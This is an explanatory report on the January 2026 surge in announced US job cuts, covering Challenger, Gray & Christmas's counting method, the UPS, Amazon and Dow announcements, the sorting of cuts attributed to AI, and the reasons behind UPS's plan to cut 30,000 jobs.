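# The companies and sectors behind the January 2026 surge in US job cuts

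## How does Challenger, Gray & Christmas count job cuts?

US-based employers announced 108,435 job cuts in January 2026, the most for any January since 2009, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The Chicago company publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts known as the Challenger report. The count is privately produced and covers planned cuts rather than completed layoffs. The firm sorts the plans by industry, place and the employer's stated reason, so any claim about who or what drove the January total depends partly on how the firm sorts them.

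Challenger, Gray & Christmas sells outplacement, a service employers buy mainly to help workers they dismiss find new jobs. James E. Challenger lost his own job at a law firm in 1961 and, according to the company's website, founded the first US outplacement company in 1966. The company's obituary of him, *James E. Challenger, Founder of Outplacement* (2019), dates the layoff report to 1993, though the company's tables of annual totals go back to 1989. The company gains from press attention to layoffs because it sells services to employers who are laying people off. It also publicizes quiet months, and the headline on its July 2026 release was that layoffs had plunged.

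### What goes into the total

The monthly reports for 2026 don't describe the counting method beyond one-line notes under the tables and occasional explanations of hard cases. The rest has to come from outside descriptions and calculations from the tables.

CME Group, which runs futures exchanges, says in a guide to the report (2026) that the count comes from state labor departments' mass-layoff data. An older handbook entry, O'Reilly's *Corporate Layoff Announcements*, describes it as a count of layoffs announced by public companies. Neither description is complete, because the tables include hospitals, charities and government agencies, and the firm cited a union's press release and a news article for one entry in July 2026. The firm evidently combines company announcements, state notices and press reports, but it does not give the share from each. Its reports also do not list every employer,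 so outsiders cannot reconstruct the total.

An announced job cut is a position that an employer says it will eliminate. According to CME Group, the count can include unfilled or planned openings as well as jobs on the current payroll, and it does not separate layoffs from attrition, in which an employer shrinks by not replacing people who leave. The count can also include workers who accept early retirement, according to a note in the January release, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), and workers who take a buyout, which is a payment for agreeing to leave. CME Group says the count misses jobs that an employer cuts in small batches over a long period.

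Some announced cuts never happen. Haver Analytics' *Challenger Job Cut Announcements Pull Back* (2013) noted this and reported a real but loose relationship between announced cuts and employment, with a 67% correlation over the previous decade between the three-month average of announced cuts and the three-month change in payroll employment.

When an employer announces a range, or a plan spread over several years, Challenger, Gray & Christmas "records the announced figure", according to a note in its *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026). The note does not specify which end of a range the firm uses. When an employer says "up to", the firm seems to count the maximum. UPS planned to cut up to 30,000 jobs during 2026, and the January release includes all 30,000.

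In November 2026 Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, announced plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts in consumer products for that month, the sector's highest monthly total since at least 2012. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had the most cuts of any state, with 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. The report gives no figure for the company's plan, but these totals are hard to explain unless Challenger counted most of the four-year program at once.

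Announced cuts appear to stay in the count even if an employer later drops or trims its plan. The O'Reilly handbook describes the series as unrevised, and the January total was still 108,435 in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2026* (2026), seven months after the announcements. The firm does correct its own mistakes. Its release for December 2025, Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026), fixed a comparison of eleven months of 2025 with all twelve of 2024.

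The firm also does not seasonally adjust its numbers, and the first quarter usually has the most cuts. From 1989 to 2025, it averaged 207,756, compared with 176,025 in the third quarter. Comparing January with earlier Januaries is therefore safer than comparing it with December. Growth in the workforce also complicates comparisons over many years. EconoFact put the civilian labor force at about 146 million in 2003 and around 170 million in 2025, so the same number of cuts is now a smaller share of workers.

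### Industry, location and jobs abroad

Challenger assigns each job cut to one of 30 industries according to the employer, not the worker's occupation. Amazon's January cuts are under Technology, although Retail and Warehousing are separate categories. Health Care/Products includes both hospitals and manufacturers of medical products. "Services" covers only companies that support other businesses, such as cleaning, staffing and outsourcing firms.

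The firm assigns job cuts to the site of the layoff or the corporate headquarters, whichever the announcement gives. The state figures are therefore a poor guide to where people lose work. Georgia had 31,415 cuts in January 2026, up from 267 a year earlier, and nearly all of the increase must have come from UPS, which has its headquarters in Atlanta but employs people across the country.

None of the firm's 2026 reports gives a rule on whether to exclude jobs abroad when a multinational announces one worldwide figure. Wolf Street, a financial blog, says the count covers US companies' cuts to their global workforce and that nobody knows what portion will fall in the United States. The tables are consistent with that. January's state figures add up to exactly 108,435, with no line for jobs overseas, so the firm either removed any foreign jobs or assigned them to a US state.

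An earlier Procter & Gamble plan suggests that Challenger, Gray & Christmas probably includes foreign jobs in its count, though it doesn't settle the question. In June 2025 P&G announced that it would cut up to 7,000 non-manufacturing jobs globally over two years, as WYSU's *P&G to cut 7,000 non-manufacturing jobs globally* (2025) reported. Subtracting the running totals in Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) from those in the July report gives 9,500 consumer-products cuts for June 2025, compared with 3,233 in May and 1,278 in July. Ohio had 10,267 cuts in June and July combined, but only 4,769 in the remaining five months of the year. These figures are consistent with the firm having recorded the whole global total at P&G's Cincinnati headquarters, although other employers could account for the increases.

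### How a cut gets its reason

The firm also categorizes each cut by the reason given in the employer's announcement. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) cautions that these stated reasons are not an independent measure of what drove the cuts.

The list of reasons changes with events. The January table had 28 lines, including one for the expiry of a tax credit for electric vehicles. By August the firm had added "Cattle Shortage" for 2,500 cuts, after the meat producer Tyson blamed a shortage. Two reasons refer to DOGE, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. The table below gives the reasons whose scope matters most for 2026, with totals from the firm's January and August reports.

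| Stated reason | What the firm files there | Cuts in 2025 | Cuts, January–August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract Loss | Cuts after an employer loses business with a customer | 16,797 | 42,042 |
| Closing | Cuts from shutting a store, unit or department | 191,480 | 91,373 |
| DOGE Actions | Direct cuts to the federal workforce and its contractors | 293,753 | No entry |
| DOGE Downstream Impact | Cuts at private and non-profit bodies that lost federal funding | 20,976 | 1,771 |
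| Voluntary Severance/Buyouts | Payments to workers who agree to leave | 1,295 | 10,419 |
| Artificial Intelligence | Cuts that the employer ties to AI | 54,836 | 116,175 |
| Technological Update (possibly AI) | New technology is the main stated reason, with AI only alluded to | 20,219 | 12 |
| Technological Update (automation) | No definition in the reports | No entry | 1,353 |
| No Reason Provided | Cuts without a stated cause | 21,918 | 1,912 |

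The reports don't define the largest general-purpose reasons, "Market/Economic Conditions", "Restructuring" and "Cost-Cutting", which plainly overlap. The list also mixes causes with methods. "Closing" and "Voluntary Severance/Buyouts" describe how employers cut jobs, and an employer might close a unit or offer buyouts because of weak demand, a lost customer or new software. A hospital that shuts a ward after its Medicaid income falls could reasonably fit two or three of these headings, and the reports give no rule for choosing among them.

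Each job is counted under only one reason, since the reasons in the January table add up to exactly the month's total of 108,435, and the July and August tables add up in the same way. When the firm writes that employers cited AI in 112,713 "job cut announcements", it means 112,713 jobs. The firm could still split one announcement between two reasons without changing the totals, but the Tyson case suggests that it doesn't usually do so. Tyson made up nearly a third of the 7,982 food-industry cuts in August, and the 2,500 cuts listed under "Cattle Shortage" are 31% of them, so the firm seems to have put the entire announcement under that heading. If that is the normal practice, when an employer names AI alongside two other causes, the AI figure includes either all of the announced cuts or none of them.

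### The line between AI and "possibly AI"

The firm began listing AI as a separate reason for job cuts in 2023. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts* (2026) gives a running total of cuts attributed to AI that starts in May of that year. In its July 2026 report, the firm used two cases to show which cuts it attributes to AI and which it does not.

Visa, the payments company, said it would cut 7% of its jobs as part of a drive for efficiency, with AI changing how the work gets done. Challenger filed those cuts under "Artificial Intelligence" and called the case straightforward. Visa only had to connect the cuts with AI in its own explanation, without showing that software was already doing the jobs.

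In the second case, Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated just 12 jobs after adopting software from a company called Datavant. The jobs were held by utilization review nurses, who check whether care meets the standards for insurance coverage. The New York State Nurses Association filed a grievance and said in a press release that the hospital was replacing people with AI. The description mattered because the nurses' new contract would require the hospital to meet union leaders if it did so. Hospital leaders called the description misleading. Datavant advertises AI tools, but the hospital had not made clear which product it was using, so Challenger chose the label "Technological Update (possibly AI)". It uses that label when a company gives new technology as the main reason for layoffs and alludes to AI without tying it directly to the cuts.

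Under this rule, the employer's stated reason matters more than the technology involved. If Montefiore had given the same explanation as its nurses' union, Challenger would presumably have counted the 12 posts under AI. They would have been only the second health care entry in that category, after 39 cuts at a California telehealth provider in October 2025.

The figures for 2025 show how much the count can depend on wording. In July of that year, IT Brew's *Worries about AI coming for your job might not be overhyped* (2025) reported about 20,000 cuts attributed to technological updates and just 75 to AI. Two weeks later, with July's announcements included, Fortune (2025) reported 20,219 for technological updates and 10,375 for AI. By December the AI total had reached 54,836, while the total for technological updates was still 20,219. No more cuts were then recorded under technological updates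 until the 12 Montefiore posts a year later.

Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, attributes the shift to a change in what companies are willing to say. Naming AI can please investors and put off employees, and in his account employers went from hedging to citing it aggressively. The numbers fit that explanation, but they would also fit a change in how the firm sorts cuts, which the reports neither mention nor rule out. In either case, part of the rise in AI-attributed cuts between early 2025 and 2026 reflects more explicit labeling. The "possibly AI" line was zero for January 2026, so that month's AI figure of 7,624 contains only cuts that the firm thought employers had explicitly tied to AI.

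### What other layoff data measure

Three public sources provide information that the Challenger report does not. One is WARN notices, which the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act requires larger employers to give, usually 60 days before a mass layoff or plant closing. Most notices list the affected office and the number of workers there, according to WARNTracker's *7.1 million employees laid off*, while a company's press release may give one figure for the whole business. The notices don't cover attrition or layoffs too small to trigger the law.

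The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), a monthly US government survey, measures layoffs that have taken place across the whole economy but does not identify the employers. Econbrowser's *Layoff Announcements* (2026) seasonally adjusted the Challenger series, plotted it against quarterly JOLTS layoffs, and found it hard to tell whether announcements come before actual layoffs.

Weekly unemployment claims count people who apply for jobless benefits. They are the quickest of the three to show a wave of layoffs, but they leave out people who lose a job and never apply. Challenger counts a cut as soon as an employer announces it, while a worker has to be out of a job, or short of hours, to file a claim, so CME Group's guide is wrong to call the Challenger report "basically a rehash" of the claims data.

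## Which industries and employers made up the 108,435 cuts?

Transportation, technology and health care made up 65% of the cuts announced in January 2026 and accounted for the whole increase over January 2025. UPS announced most of the transportation cuts, with 30,000, and Amazon announced most of the technology cuts, with 16,000. The chemicals maker Dow was third among employers, with about 4,500.

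### Cuts by industry

The table shows the twelve industries with the most cuts, using figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surge in January; Highest January Total Since 2009* (2026). The row above the total combines the other eighteen industries.

| Industry | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transportation | 1,412 | 31,243 | +29,831 |
| Technology | 7,488 | 22,291 | +14,803 |
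| Health care and health products | 2,876 | 17,107 | +14,231 |
| Chemicals | 1,724 | 4,701 | +2,977 |
| Finance | 4,529 | 3,635 | −894 |
| Retail | 6,419 | 3,193 | −3,226 |
| Aerospace and defense | 82 | 2,751 | +2,669 |
| Automotive | 4,549 | 2,635 | −1,914 |
| Services | 4,930 | 2,523 | −2,407 |
| Consumer products | 2,322 | 2,486 | +164 |
| Warehousing | 2,709 | 2,339 | −370 |
| Apparel | 633 | 2,055 | +1,422 |
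| All others | 10,122 | 11,476 | +1,354 |
| Total | 49,795 | 108,435 | +58,640 |

Cuts in the three largest industries rose by 58,865, from 11,776 a year earlier to 70,641, while the overall total rose by 58,640. Cuts in all the other industries combined therefore fell by 225, or less than 1%. Thirteen of these industries announced more cuts than a year earlier, thirteen announced fewer, and the legal industry announced none in either month.

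The cuts don't look like a general wave of layoffs. Cuts in retail and services, which had the second and third most in January 2025, both fell by about half. Cuts rose sharply in some smaller industries, most of all in aerospace, but a single company's plan can change the monthly figure for an industry of this size by a thousand or more.

Employers in 29 of the 30 industries in the report's full table announced cuts in January. Wallace (2026), in the CNN story *The job market was already ‘slim pickings.’*, wrote that the announcements "were limited to five industries", but the five she named are the ones in a top-five table on the report's summary page. The other 24 industries announced 29,458 cuts, or 27% of the total.

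CBS News' *Layoffs jumped in January as companies pull back on hiring* (2026) put media fifth, with 510 cuts, but media ranked 22nd and finance was fifth. The error probably arose because the firm's press release discusses media right after chemicals. The firm comments on media every month, regardless of how many jobs the sector cuts.

### Three employers, nearly half the total

UPS, Amazon and Dow together announced about 50,500 cuts, or 47% of the January total. UPS and Amazon alone made up 42%. Transport Topics' *Companies Announce Most Job Cuts for Any January Since 2009* (2026) also attributes almost half of the month's cuts to the three companies.

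UPS, which was winding down much of its delivery work for Amazon, accounted for 96% of the transportation cuts. Amazon, which said it was removing layers of management, accounted for 72% of the technology cuts. Dow, which cited AI and automation, accounted for nearly all the chemical industry's cuts. That industry's monthly total was its highest since February 2016, when most of the cuts also came from Dow, as part of its merger with DuPont.

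Without these companies, cuts in all three industries would have fallen from the year before. The rest of transportation announced 1,243 cuts, compared with 1,412 for the whole industry in January 2025. The rest of technology announced 6,291, compared with 7,488, and the rest of chemicals about 200, compared with 1,724. Technology's place in the table also depends on how the firm classifies Amazon. If the firm had counted Amazon's cuts under retail, retail would have shown a large increase and technology a decrease.

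Without UPS, the January 2026 total would have been 78,435. Without UPS and Amazon, it would have been 62,435, still 25% above January 2025. The increase of 14,231 in health care cuts more than accounts for the remaining gap of 12,640. If health care is also excluded from both months, January 2026 has 45,328 cuts and January 2025 has 46,919.

These subtractions slightly understate January 2026 relative to January 2025, because they remove the biggest announcements only from 2026. January 2025 had large plans too. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *January 2025 Job Cuts Announced by US-Based Companies Rise 28% to 49,795* (2025) shows 4,150 cuts in Nebraska that month, up from 13 a year earlier, which suggests one or two big employers. But no industry reached 8,000 cuts that month, so no plan was close to the size of those at UPS or Amazon.

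After Dow, the size of the known plans drops quickly. Reuters' *FACTBOX-Corporate America continues job cuts in 2026 in efficiency push* (2026) listed these other January announcements with a number attached:

| Employer | Announced cuts |
| --- | --- |
| Autodesk (software) | About 1,000 |
| Citigroup (banking) | About 1,000 |
| Home Depot (retail) | 800 |
| Pinterest (social media) | Fewer than 780 |
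| Nike (apparel) | 775 |
| Tronox (pigments) | 550, in China |
| FedEx (delivery) | Up to 500, in France |
| Angi (home services) | About 350 |

These cuts total fewer than 6,000 jobs, even including those in China and France, which the firm may not have counted. Excluding UPS, Amazon and Dow, about 58,000 cuts remain, so about nine-tenths of the remainder came from employers that are not on the Reuters list or gave no number. Health care accounts for the largest share of these, but the firm's release does not name the hospitals or companies involved.

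The January figure also leaves out layoffs that took place that month but were announced earlier. Tyson began laying off workers at its plant in Lexington, Nebraska, on January 20, according to the Associated Press' *Layoffs are piling up, heightening worker anxiety* (2026). The plant employed 3,200 people, but Tyson had announced the closure in November. The January count has only 294 cuts for Nebraska and 1,354 for the whole food industry.

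### The same employers in the state figures

Georgia, Michigan and Washington had 70,655 of the January cuts between them, up from 5,857 a year earlier. Cuts in the rest of the country fell by 14%. This pattern mostly reflects where a few employers have their headquarters. UPS is based in Atlanta, Amazon in Seattle and Dow in Midland, Michigan.

Washington's total of 19,526 is large enough to include all 16,000 of Amazon's cuts, although Reuters described them as worldwide. In its message to staff, Amazon (2026) offered "most US-based employees" 90 days to look for another role, which implies that some of the people affected worked elsewhere. If all 16,000 cuts were recorded under Seattle, as the state total suggests, both the Washington and national figures include jobs abroad.

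The 19,714 cuts attributed to Michigan were planned, and many of them may fall in other states, though Michigan Public's *Michigan lost more jobs in January than every state but one* (2026) counted them as jobs lost in Michigan. Dow accounts for at most 4,500 of them, and the automotive industry announced only 2,635 cuts nationwide.

Much of the rest is probably in health care, but that part of the count may be an error. Trinity Health, a hospital operator based in Michigan, cut 10.5% of its revenue-cycle jobs (billing and collections) in January, according to Healthcare Dive. The firm that compiled the count may have applied that percentage to all 133,000 Trinity employees.

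### Cuts by stated reason

The next table sorts the same cuts by the reason the firm assigned. The January 2025 release did not list AI as a reason for cuts, and the reasons it listed add up to that month's total, so the AI figure must have been zero.

| Stated reason | January 2025 | January 2026 | Share of January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contract Loss | 1,087 | 30,784 | 28.4% |
| Market/Economic Conditions | 8,159 | 28,392 | 26.2% |
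| Restructuring | 12,618 | 20,044 | 18.5% |
| Closing | 16,123 | 12,738 | 11.7% |
| Artificial Intelligence | 0 | 7,624 | 7.0% |
| Cost-Cutting | 2,425 | 3,832 | 3.5% |
| Demand Downturn | 1,328 | 2,172 | 2.0% |
| No Reason Provided | 6,810 | 0 | 0% |
| All others | 1,245 | 2,849 | 2.6% |

The "all others" row for 2026 includes 1,100 cuts blamed on the end of the electric-vehicle tax credit, 826 on lost federal funding, 499 on mergers and 294 on tariffs. The remaining 130 fall under domestic relocation, financial losses and consolidation.

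The firm publishes separate tables by industry and by reason, but none that combines them, and it doesn't list which reason it assigned to each employer's cuts. Most matches between employers and reasons are therefore inferences. Some are fairly safe if the firm assigns each announcement a single reason, as it seems to do.

The 30,000 UPS cuts are the safest to match to a reason in the Challenger, Gray & Christmas report. Only "Contract Loss", with 30,784 cuts, was large enough to include them. The Associated Press reported that UPS would make the cuts through buyouts and attrition, but Challenger recorded no voluntary buyouts in January, so it evidently classified the cuts by cause rather than method. The UPS cuts alone were nearly twice the 16,797 that Challenger recorded under contract loss in all of 2025.

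Amazon's 16,000 cuts can't be among the 7,624 attributed to AI. Other cuts account for nearly all of the "Contract Loss" total, so Amazon's fit only under "Restructuring" or "Market/Economic Conditions". Restructuring is the better guess because the firm's release describes the cuts that way.

If Amazon's cuts are counted under restructuring, Dow's must be counted elsewhere, because the two companies' cuts total about 20,500 and the restructuring category has only 20,044. Reuters described Dow's plan as a restructuring, but Dow emphasized AI and automation in its release, so its cuts are most likely counted under AI. They would then make up 59% of January's AI-attributed cuts.

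The match is much looser for health care. Andy Challenger attributed the sector's cuts to inflation, high labor costs and lower payments from Medicaid and Medicare, the public insurance programs. Those reasons best fit "Market/Economic Conditions", and if all 17,107 cuts were counted there, they would make up 60% of that category. Some could just as well belong under "Closing" or "Cost-Cutting".

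CME Group's commentary on the January figures took the three leading reasons for the cuts as a sign that business activity was shrinking. That is a broad conclusion to draw when one company accounts for almost all the cuts attributed to the first reason, hospitals may account for most of the second, and another company probably accounts for most of the third.

### How January 2026 compares with earlier Januaries

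The January 2026 total was the highest for a January since 2009, but it was only slightly above the 102,943 cuts announced in January 2023 and less than half the 241,749 announced in January 2009, during the Great Recession. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Jan ’23 Recession or Correction?* (2023) also called the 2023 total the highest for a January since 2009. The firm's *Job Cuts Announced By US-Based Companies Surge 136% to 82,307* (2024) described January 2024 as the highest January since 2009 apart from January 2023.

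| January | Announced cuts | Three largest industries | Their share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 102,943 | Technology 41,829; retail 13,000; finance 10,603 | 64% |
| 2024 | 82,307 | Finance 23,238; technology 15,806; food 6,656 | 56% |
| 2025 | 49,795 | Technology 7,488; retail 6,419; services 4,930 | 38% |
| 2026 | 108,435 | Transportation 31,243; technology 22,291; health care 17,107 | 65% |

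The 118% increase from January 2025 looks large partly because that month had the fewest cuts of any January since 2022, when the firm recorded 19,064, its lowest January total. The January 2026 figure is 5% above January 2023, 32% above January 2024, and 38% above the average for the three previous Januaries (78,348). Without the UPS cuts, it would have been almost equal to that average.

The top three industries made up nearly the same share of cuts in January 2023, when technology companies were laying off workers after the pandemic hiring boom. The leading industry changes from year to year, and transportation led in January 2026 because of one company.

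January 2026 exceeds January 2023 by only 5,492 cuts, which is small compared with the uncertainty in some of the entries. UPS said "up to" 30,000, and Amazon's plan covered staff outside the United States. If the firm did misread the Trinity announcement, it overcounted by roughly 14,000 cuts, and correcting the error would put January 2026 below January 2023 but hardly change the comparison with 2009.

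Announced job cuts fell quickly after January. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Layoffs Plunge 55% to 48,307 in February; Hiring Plans Down 56% YTD* (2026) counted 459 cuts in transportation in February, 2,121 in health care and none in chemicals. Technology cuts fell less steeply, to 11,039. January and February together had 156,742 cuts, fewer than the same two months of 2023, 2024 or 2025.

Transportation companies had announced 45,685 cuts for the year by the end of November, according to Blumenfeld. About two-thirds of those came from the UPS plan in January.

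## Why did UPS plan to cut up to 30,000 jobs?

UPS planned the cuts mainly because it was giving up about half of the parcels it delivered for Amazon, its largest customer. It had decided that much of this work wasn't worth keeping, and with fewer parcels it needed fewer drivers, package handlers and buildings. UPS was also automating its sorting centers, which reduced the need for workers, but it didn't say how many of the 30,000 job cuts were due to automation.

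### Why UPS wanted fewer Amazon parcels

Amazon supplied more than 13% of UPS's revenue at its peak during the pandemic. But Amazon was also a growing competitor in delivery, and UPS lost money on about 60% of its Amazon business, according to FreightWaves' *UPS sees higher profits in 2026 from network, Amazon downsizing* (2026). The unprofitable work was delivering parcels from Amazon's own warehouses. UPS did better on returns and on parcels from independent retailers that sell through Amazon.

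Brian Dykes, UPS's chief financial officer, told Fortune (2025) that UPS's and Amazon's strategies had diverged. Amazon had built warehouses for short trips to the customer's door, while UPS had designed its network for long distances and complex shipments. A short trip usually brings in less money than a long one, but UPS still has to sort, load and deliver the parcel. If the price covers that labor but not the parcel's share of building and vehicle costs, UPS loses money on the parcel once it counts all its costs.

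In January 2025, UPS announced that it had agreed with Amazon to cut the volume it handled for Amazon by more than half by the second half of 2026 (ClickOrlando, 2025). UPS called this business "extraordinarily dilutive" to its margins (CTV News, 2026), meaning that it lowered the company's average profit per dollar of revenue. By the end of 2025, UPS was handling about 1 million fewer Amazon parcels a day, and it planned to shed another million in 2026. It carried about 20 million parcels a day in total in the United States in the last quarter of 2025.

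Giving up unprofitable parcels raises profits only if UPS also cuts the costs of handling them. Its variable costs, mostly hours worked, fall as soon as it stops handling the parcels. UPS classes operational positions as semi-variable costs and buildings as fixed costs, and Carol Tomé, the chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that "reductions in fixed and semi-variable costs lag". Until UPS cut those positions and closed those buildings, it was paying for a larger network than it needed.

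The 2026 results show this lag. UPS's US operating margin rose from about 4% in the first quarter to about 8% in the second, when most of the drivers who had taken a buyout left. Other costs, including leased aircraft and the start of a new contract with the Postal Service, had also lowered the first-quarter margin, so the job cuts explain only part of the improvement.

### The plan of January 27, 2026

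On its January 27, 2026, earnings call, UPS said it expected to cut up to 30,000 operational positions during the year. These positions include drivers and package handlers, according to Transport Topics' *UPS Plans on Revenue of $89.7B in 2026, Above Expectations* (2026). Dykes said UPS would make the cuts through attrition and a second voluntary buyout for full-time drivers.

UPS also planned to cut about 25 million hours of labor and to close 24 buildings in the first half of the year. Nando Cesarone, another executive, said that 60 or 70 more buildings were worth assessing. Dykes said the savings would total $3 billion and were related to the Amazon reduction.

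The 30,000 positions were about 6% of the 490,000 employees worldwide reported in CBS News' *UPS to slash workforce by up to 30,000 jobs this year* (2026). But many of the positions were probably part-time. Dividing 25 million hours by 30,000 positions gives about 830 hours each, or 16 hours a week. This is a rough estimate, because some positions would have disappeared partway through the year and UPS didn't say that the two targets covered exactly the same work. Fortune reported that most of the operational cuts in 2025 were also to part-time roles.

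The size of the plan fits the Amazon explanation. In 2025 UPS cut its Amazon volume by about 1 million parcels a day, and cut 26.9 million hours of labor and 33,000 non-seasonal positions. For 2026 it planned to cut the same number of Amazon parcels and slightly fewer hours and positions. The comparison isn't exact, because in 2025 UPS also turned away other low-priced e-commerce parcels, and demand for delivery was weak across the industry.

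Some of the driver cuts probably had more to do with the Postal Service than with Amazon. UPS used to pay the Postal Service to make the final delivery for its economy product, now called Ground Saver. It ended that arrangement over price increases and used its own drivers instead, but this cost more. An analyst on the January call put the 2025 cost at $400 million to $500 million.

UPS then agreed to hand back some of the deliveries, which left its drivers with fewer stops. Dykes said UPS would recover the extra cost over time as it adjusted driver staffing to match, and that the buyout could also reflect the change in Ground Saver stops.

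UPS would have had a reason to want fewer workers even if it had kept all of its Amazon business. It has a costly contract with 330,000 members of the Teamsters union, and an analyst on the call pointed out that wage increases were due to get larger in the contract's fifth year. Tomé replied that a smaller workforce would reduce the cost of those increases.

### Whether this was a "contract loss"

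Challenger evidently counted the UPS cuts under "Contract Loss", and it described the company as "severing ties" with Amazon. Both descriptions are misleading without qualification, because UPS chose to give up the work and kept a large part of its Amazon business.

Roughly 2 million Amazon parcels a day remain with UPS if the 2 million it gave up were about half of Amazon's volume. Amazon still provided 9% of UPS's revenue in mid-2026, or about $2 billion a quarter, according to Statementdog's English and Chinese transcript of the July earnings call, *聯合包裹運送服務公司 (UPS) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Tomé said on the call that Amazon would remain an important customer.

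Amazon's share of UPS's revenue was only about one percentage point lower than a year earlier, even though UPS had cut about a million more Amazon parcels a day in the first half of 2026 alone. This supports UPS's claim that the parcels it gave up paid poorly, but doesn't prove it, because UPS may also have raised its prices or done more of the work it wanted to keep.

"Contract Loss" describes how the jobs disappeared, since workers had less to do once a customer's parcels were gone. But the label could suggest that Amazon took its business elsewhere against UPS's wishes. "Restructuring" or "Cost-Cutting" would describe the decision at least as well. Using "Contract Loss" for the UPS cuts made it the most common stated reason for job cuts in January, even though nearly all the cuts under that label came from UPS's decision to drop work it considered unprofitable.

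### How much automation contributed

UPS is mainly automating the sorting of parcels. It installed automation in 57 buildings in 2025, had 127 automated buildings by January 2026 and planned to add 24 more in 2026. Automated buildings handled 66.5% of its US volume at the end of 2025, and UPS aimed to raise this to 68% by the end of 2026. Tomé said that handling a parcel costs 28% less in an automated building than in a conventional one.

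UPS has also fitted its delivery vehicles with radio-tag readers, which identify parcels without a worker scanning them. Tomé said in July that this technology was eliminating hundreds of millions of manual scans a year.

Dykes listed the hours, positions and buildings as costs to remove along with the Amazon parcels, and mentioned further automation separately. UPS did not attribute a number of the 30,000 cuts to automation, and Dykes did not attribute any to AI, which matters for estimates of AI's share of the January total.

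It's hard, though, to separate automation from the loss of Amazon parcels as causes of the cuts. Cesarone said that UPS was closing older buildings that needed "a lot of labor" and moving their work to automated ones. When one of these older buildings closes, package handlers' jobs disappear partly because there are fewer parcels and partly because machines can sort the rest.

UPS had also planned to automate before it decided to reduce its Amazon work. Asked about wages, Dykes said that when the company signed its 2023 contract with the Teamsters, it already knew it would invest in a network that needed less labor. UPS would therefore probably have needed fewer package handlers even if it had kept its Amazon work, although it might have cut the jobs more slowly.

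A rough calculation suggests the new automation planned for 2026 was a small part of the savings. If automated buildings handle parcels 28% more cheaply, raising their share of volume from 66.5% to 68% lowers the average cost per parcel by about 0.5%. UPS's US business had costs of about $55 billion in 2025, so this would save just under $300 million a year, or about a tenth of the $3 billion target.

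That estimate may be too low, because UPS automated faster than planned and machines it installed in 2025 may have led to some of the 2026 job cuts. The share of volume going through automated buildings rose from 64% in June 2025 to 68.5% in June 2026. The same calculation for those 12 months gives savings of about $850 million, more than a quarter of the target.

Both estimates assume that the 28% difference applies to the full cost of a parcel and comes from the machines. If newer buildings also handle parcels more cheaply because they are larger or better located, automation contributed less. The estimates also measure money rather than jobs, and machines that replace workers could account for a larger share of the job cuts than of the savings.

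### The driver buyouts and the Teamsters

UPS first offered buyouts to its full-time drivers in 2025. The Teamsters strongly opposed the offer and called it insufficient. UPS did not disclose how many drivers accepted, but FreightWaves estimated that 2,000 did.

The second offer, in 2026, was much larger. UPS accepted about 7,500 drivers into its Driver Choice Program, and 77% of them were due to leave in April, according to MarketBeat (2026). The Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) reported that the union's leaders and local chapters fought this program too. Tomé responded that the program was "oversubscribed" and that UPS had turned some drivers away.

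The high demand shows that many drivers wanted to leave on these terms. But it doesn't settle the dispute, because an offer can appeal to individual drivers while reducing the number of full-time union jobs.

UPS recorded an after-tax charge of $891 million in the second quarter, mostly for the driver buyouts, according to Post & Parcel's *UPS* (2026). That is at most about $119,000 after tax for each of the 7,500 drivers.

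The program could account for only a quarter of the 30,000 cuts, so UPS needed about 22,500 more from attrition or other sources. Some of these may have been seasonal jobs, since UPS included a fall in seasonal positions in its 2025 total. Dykes did not say in January whether the 2026 target would also include them.

### What happened to the plan

UPS finished reducing its Amazon work on schedule. Dykes told Fortune (2026) that the drawdown ended with the second quarter. UPS (2026) said it had eliminated about 2 million Amazon parcels a day. UPS closed 45 buildings in the first half of the year, compared with the 24 it had identified in January, and planned to close several more.

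It's less clear how many of the 30,000 positions UPS had eliminated by then, because its figures cover different periods:

| When UPS gave the figure | Operational positions | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | About 20,000 | Planned cuts |
| October 2025 | About 34,000 | Cuts in the first nine months of 2025 |
| January 2026 | 48,000 | Cuts in 2025, including 15,000 fewer seasonal positions than in 2024 |
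| January 2026 | Up to 30,000 | Planned cuts in 2026 |
| April 2026 | Nearly 25,000 | First quarter of 2026 compared with first quarter of 2025 |
| July 2026 | Nearly 30,000 | First half of 2026 compared with first half of 2025 |
| July 2026 | Nearly 78,000 | Cuts in 2025 and 2026 combined |

The 48,000 figure is especially confusing because it matches an earlier total that counted different jobs. In October 2025, Newsday reported about 48,000 job cuts at UPS, made up of 34,000 operational positions and about 14,000 other jobs, mostly in management. The January figure leaves out management but includes seasonal jobs. PYMNTS's *UPS Exits Volume Race, Bets on Healthcare, Cross-Border and B2B* put the 2025 reductions at more than 60,000, roughly the sum of the January figure and the management cuts.

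By either count, UPS cut more jobs in 2025 than it planned to cut in 2026. The January 2026 announcement was the second stage of that reduction, although Challenger counted it as new that month.

The July figure of nearly 30,000 includes cuts made in 2025, so it doesn't show that UPS had already met its target for 2026. Dykes was comparing the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025, and UPS had already counted the positions it eliminated in the second half of 2025 in that year's 48,000. By the end of March 2026, before most of the drivers in the buyout had left, UPS already had nearly 25,000 fewer positions than a year earlier. Much of that decline must therefore date from 2025.

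*UPS Completes Amazon Pullback, Turns Focus to Higher-Value B2B Freight* (Distribution Strategy Group, 2026) reported that UPS had eliminated 30,000 operational positions "over the past year". That wording is closer to what Dykes said than "since January" would be.

Dykes said that UPS "will have eliminated" nearly 78,000 positions, which equals the 48,000 cut in 2025 plus the 30,000 planned for 2026. He seems to have added the full 2026 target to the previous year's total rather than counting the positions gone by July, so his figure doesn't show how many were gone by then either.

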